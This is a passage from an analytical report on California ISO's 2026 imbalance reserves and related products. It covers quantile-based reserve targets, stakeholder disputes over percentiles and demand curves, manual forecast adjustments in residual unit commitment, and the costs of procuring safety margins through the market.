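| Ramp available from A | 0 MW | 20 MW |
| Ramp available from B | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Total ramp available | 50 MW | 70 MW |
| Production cost, hourly rate | $15,600 | $16,000 |

The software moves 20 MW of production from A to B, which costs about $33 over five minutes. A gives up a profit of $20 on each megawatt-hour it does not produce, and that lost profit sets the price of flexibility. Output still equals demand. If an operator had raised the forecast instead, the software would have scheduled energy that nobody was using.

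The product did not end manual changes to the forecast. Operators began making large morning and evening additions in 2017, the year after CAISO introduced the product. They might have added more without it, but the timing shows it did not meet their main need.

One reason is that the product looks only minutes ahead, while operators preparing for the evening peak must plan for the next few hours. CAISO explains that operators have traditionally raised the hour-ahead forecast because the hour-ahead run is the last chance to schedule additional imports. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring still recommends a real-time uncertainty product in its 2025 annual report.

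### Imbalance reserves

Imbalance reserves apply the same idea a day ahead. CAISO introduced them on May 1, 2026, when the extended day-ahead market opened with two areas run by PacifiCorp, a western utility. They cover differences between the day-ahead and real-time forecasts of net load, and changes in net load within the hour that flat hourly schedules miss.

The software buys upward and downward reserves at the same time as energy. Unit owners can bid up to $55 per MWh, and a unit that receives an award must be available to the real-time market. Forecast errors in different areas partly cancel out, so the areas need less reserve together than they would separately. In July 2026 this reduced the upward requirement by an average of about 510 MW, of which CAISO's share was 350 MW.

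A demand curve limits how much CAISO will pay for imbalance reserves. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring criticised the curve's assumptions in *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026). The curve assumes that a shortage of imbalance reserves would leave CAISO short of the reserves it holds for sudden failures, at a cost of at least $247 per MWh. On that assumption, a megawatt with a 10% chance of being needed is worth $24.70.

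The monitor replied that the real-time market has other ways to cover an error. If another unit could cover it for an extra $100, the same megawatt would be worth only $10. This is a good objection on most days, but a weaker one during a heat wave, when the other units may already be running.

A new product can depend on a characteristic the day-ahead software still represents poorly, such as the charge a battery needs to supply reserves. The software uses a multiplier to estimate that charge. At the launch setting of 45%, the software would count a 100 MW award lasting four hours as needing 180 MWh, but the battery would need 400 MWh if CAISO used the full award.

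CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring points out that nothing in the real-time market preserves the charge a battery needs to deliver its reserve. A battery can sell its energy at 17:00 and be unable to deliver its reserve at 20:00. In its *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation on April* (2026), the department saw no evidence that a higher multiplier would solve this. An operator who doubts that the reserve will be there still has a reason to intervene.

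### How a statistical forecast sets the requirement

CAISO sizes these products with quantile regression, which estimates the level that an outcome should stay below with a chosen probability under given conditions, rather than the average outcome. CAISO's version, called mosaic quantile regression, combines separate estimates for demand, wind and solar. The requirement can therefore be higher on a cloudy, windy day than on a clear, calm one without an operator having to judge the difference.

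Let y be the actual forecast error, q the model's estimate and τ the target percentile, written as a fraction. The model chooses its estimates to minimise the total of these penalties over past data:

- τ × (y − q) if the error was larger than the estimate;
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it was smaller.

At the 90th percentile, each missing megawatt is weighted 0.9 and each surplus megawatt 0.1, so choosing this target treats a shortage as nine times as bad as a surplus of the same size. Someone must choose that ratio, because the model can estimate the errors but cannot determine how to weigh them.

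The Public Advocates Office, which represents consumers at the California Public Utilities Commission, estimated what different targets would cost in CAISO's area. Its figures are rough because it multiplied the results of a simulation for one day, March 12, 2026, by 365.

| Upward and downward percentiles | Share of errors covered | Cost of a missing megawatt relative to a surplus one | Estimated cost per year |
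|---|---|---|---|
| 75th and 25th | 50% | 3 times | $17 million |
| 90th and 10th | 80% | 9 times | $66 million |
| 97.5th and 2.5th | 95% | 39 times | $160 million |

Moving from the lowest target to the middle one covers another 30% of errors for $49 million. The next step covers only another 15% and costs $94 million.

### How CAISO set and reset the target

CAISO originally planned to use the 97.5th percentile but proposed the 90th at launch after market participants asked for less. The Public Advocates Office wanted the 75th, with daily changes later. It noted that California already requires suppliers to have capacity under contract and to offer much of it to the market.

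The monitor also wanted a lower target, because CAISO had seldom gone above the 75th percentile in residual unit commitment. In early April the monitor doubted that the 90th percentile would reduce the requirement much. By the end of the month it had accepted CAISO's results showing a significant reduction, but it still wanted CAISO to be ready to lower the target.

The California Energy Storage Alliance, whose members stand to earn money from these reserves, took the opposite view. It argued in CAISO's *Comments on 2/26 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026) that the demand curve already prevents CAISO from buying reserves that cost more than they are worth. This holds only if the curve measures their worth correctly, which the monitor disputes. In CAISO's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026), the alliance did not oppose the launch settings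 but warned that they would make the reserves less effective.

The 90th percentile applied from May 1, but only to the day-ahead market itself. Under a CAISO operating procedure, staff can still raise the forecast in residual unit commitment, using a target based on the 97.5th percentile. The share of that target depends on the day's peak demand. It is 50% for a peak from 37,000 to 41,999 MW and 100% from 42,000 MW upwards. The addition is

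addition to the forecast = share × 97.5th percentile requirement − imbalance reserves already bought

*CAISO’s load-balancing EDAM math doesn’t add up, says CPUC staff* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that staff at the California Public Utilities Commission questioned the results and asked for an explanation. CAISO had added 592 MW to the forecast for one hour on June 11, citing a reserve deficiency, but the staff could find no shortage of reserves in CAISO's area that day. *ISO’s Responses to Stakeholder Comments for June’s report* (CAISO, 2026) sets out the calculation for that hour and for a much larger addition in August.

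| | June 11, 13:00–14:00 | August 4, 17:00–18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5th percentile requirement | 3,219 MW | 4,487 MW |
| Share that applies | 50% | 100% |
| Target | 1,610 MW | 4,487 MW |
| Imbalance reserves counted | 1,017 MW | 896 MW |
| Addition to the forecast | 592 MW | About 3,590 MW |

The staff had compared the reserves with the 90th percentile requirement, so both sides' figures could be right. CAISO had met its market target but not the higher target it uses afterwards.

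CAISO also changed the calculation after June 11. It now counts only reserves bought for its own area, not those that support PacifiCorp's areas. Under the new method, the June addition would have been about 735 MW. The change is sensible because CAISO cannot rely on capacity that the market has reserved for other areas.

The staff's harder question was how moving from the 90th to the 97.5th percentile could raise the August requirement almost fivefold. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the requirement would rise by only about half. CAISO's arithmetic shows where the numbers came from, but not why the two percentiles are so far apart.

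The method may explain much of the gap. CAISO labels its 97.5th percentile figures "Histogram", which suggests that they come from the overall spread of past errors rather than a regression on the day's conditions. If so, a few very bad past days could raise the figure even when the regression predicts an ordinary evening.

The table of peak loads also creates a large jump in the addition. If the forecast peak on August 4 had been 41,999 MW, with all else equal, the addition would have been about 1,350 MW instead of 3,590 MW. An operator using judgement would be unlikely to treat two such similar days so differently, although the fixed rule makes the decision easier to check.

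### Did manual adjustments fall?

Adjustments in residual unit commitment fell sharply after the launch. CAISO made none in May 2026 and made them in only 19 hours in June. In July, the first month of sustained summer demand, adjustments were still far below the previous year's level. These figures come from *Department of Market Monitoring report* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a memo by the head of CAISO's market monitor.

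| Adjustments in residual unit commitment | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with an adjustment | 452 | 139 |
| Share of all hours | 61% | 19% |
| Largest adjustment | 4,670 MW | 3,500 MW |
| Average over all hours | 835 MW | 125 MW |

CAISO's adjustments also became smaller. The averages imply about 670 MW per adjusted hour in July 2026, roughly half the July 2025 figure.

CAISO attributes the reduction to the new reserves and the sharing of resources between areas. Part of the reduction follows directly from the formula, which subtracts reserves already bought. On June 11, for example, the addition would have been 1,610 MW if the day-ahead market had bought none. But one month's comparison cannot isolate the effect of these changes, because CAISO introduced the peak-load rule at about the same time and summer conditions in its area were moderate. Demand peaked at 43,625 MW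 in July, about 2,000 MW below the planning forecast.

The real-time evidence is less favourable. Changes to the hour-ahead forecast had been low since the winter pilot, so the new reserves cannot explain the low level in May. The changes rose to 3,500 MW in July despite the reserves. CAISO cites high demand across the West and the risk of wildfires.

The Energy Authority, a company that trades power for public utilities, asked why operators considered the day-ahead purchases insufficient in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets but not in the five-minute market. CAISO added some discussion to its July report and said it would consider further analysis. The pattern resembles the evening adjustments of 2025.

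### Has the caution only moved?

Although manual adjustments fell, critics can still argue that CAISO is just as cautious as before, but now through the market. The monitor's figures partly support this. From May to July 2026, CAISO and PacifiCorp bought an average of about 1,550 MW of upward capacity in residual unit commitment, with CAISO accounting for 97% of it. In the same months of 2025, CAISO alone bought 1,470 MW. Imbalance reserves are a separate purchase, so total protection may have increased.

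Much more of the cost now appears in payments to suppliers. Before May 2026, suppliers with capacity contracts had to offer that capacity to residual unit commitment at zero and received no extra payment. In the previous year, the capacity would have cost $10.6 million a month at market prices, but CAISO paid only about 2% of that. The monthly cost is now $10.3 million, and suppliers keep nearly all of it. Imbalance reserves cost another $10.6 million over the three months.

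CAISO denies that such payments are simply an added cost. Replying to earlier estimates, it said customers already paid for similar services through uplift, real-time costs and capacity contracts. This is plausible, because a supplier that earns more from the market can accept less for a contract. But contracts take time to change, and the Public Advocates Office objected that CAISO had not estimated how much the other costs would fall.

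The reserves have at least cost less than critics expected. Payments over three months totaled $10.6 million across CAISO's area and PacifiCorp's two areas. The Public Advocates Office's estimate for the 90th percentile works out to about $16.5 million over three months for CAISO's area alone, and the state commission's energy staff had estimated $218 million a year.

The Six Cities, a group of municipal utilities in Southern California, raised a different concern, citing a CAISO presentation that showed the market had made very limited use of the reserves to cover forecast errors. Low use is weak evidence of waste, since a reserve sized for the 90th percentile should be fully used only about a tenth of the time. A better test is whether the reserves cover more errors than their target implies, as the old 50th percentile adjustments did. The state commission's staff pointed out a more serious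 problem, which was that only about 80% of the upward reserve was available in real time.

Procuring the safety margin through the market brings competition and a visible price, and it also lets outsiders challenge the size of the margin. They could challenge the June and August additions because CAISO publishes the requirements. If an operator had chosen 592 MW from experience, they would have had no formula to check.

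A fixed target can also keep precautions in place on days that may not need them. In 2025, operators could decide that a quiet day needed no adjustment, but the day-ahead market now has a reserve requirement every day. The requirement is not necessarily higher than before, despite the higher percentile. In the June and August hours it was about 900 MW, less than the average of 1,052 MW or more that operators added in 2025 under a nominal 50th percentile target. The monitor has proposed using different percentiles in different market runs, which would let CAISO lower the daily purchase without giving up protection on high-risk days.

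On the hottest days, most of the safety margin still comes from outside the market. For the August 4 hour, the day-ahead market supplied 896 MW of the 4,487 MW that CAISO wanted for its own area. The other 80% came from an addition to the forecast.
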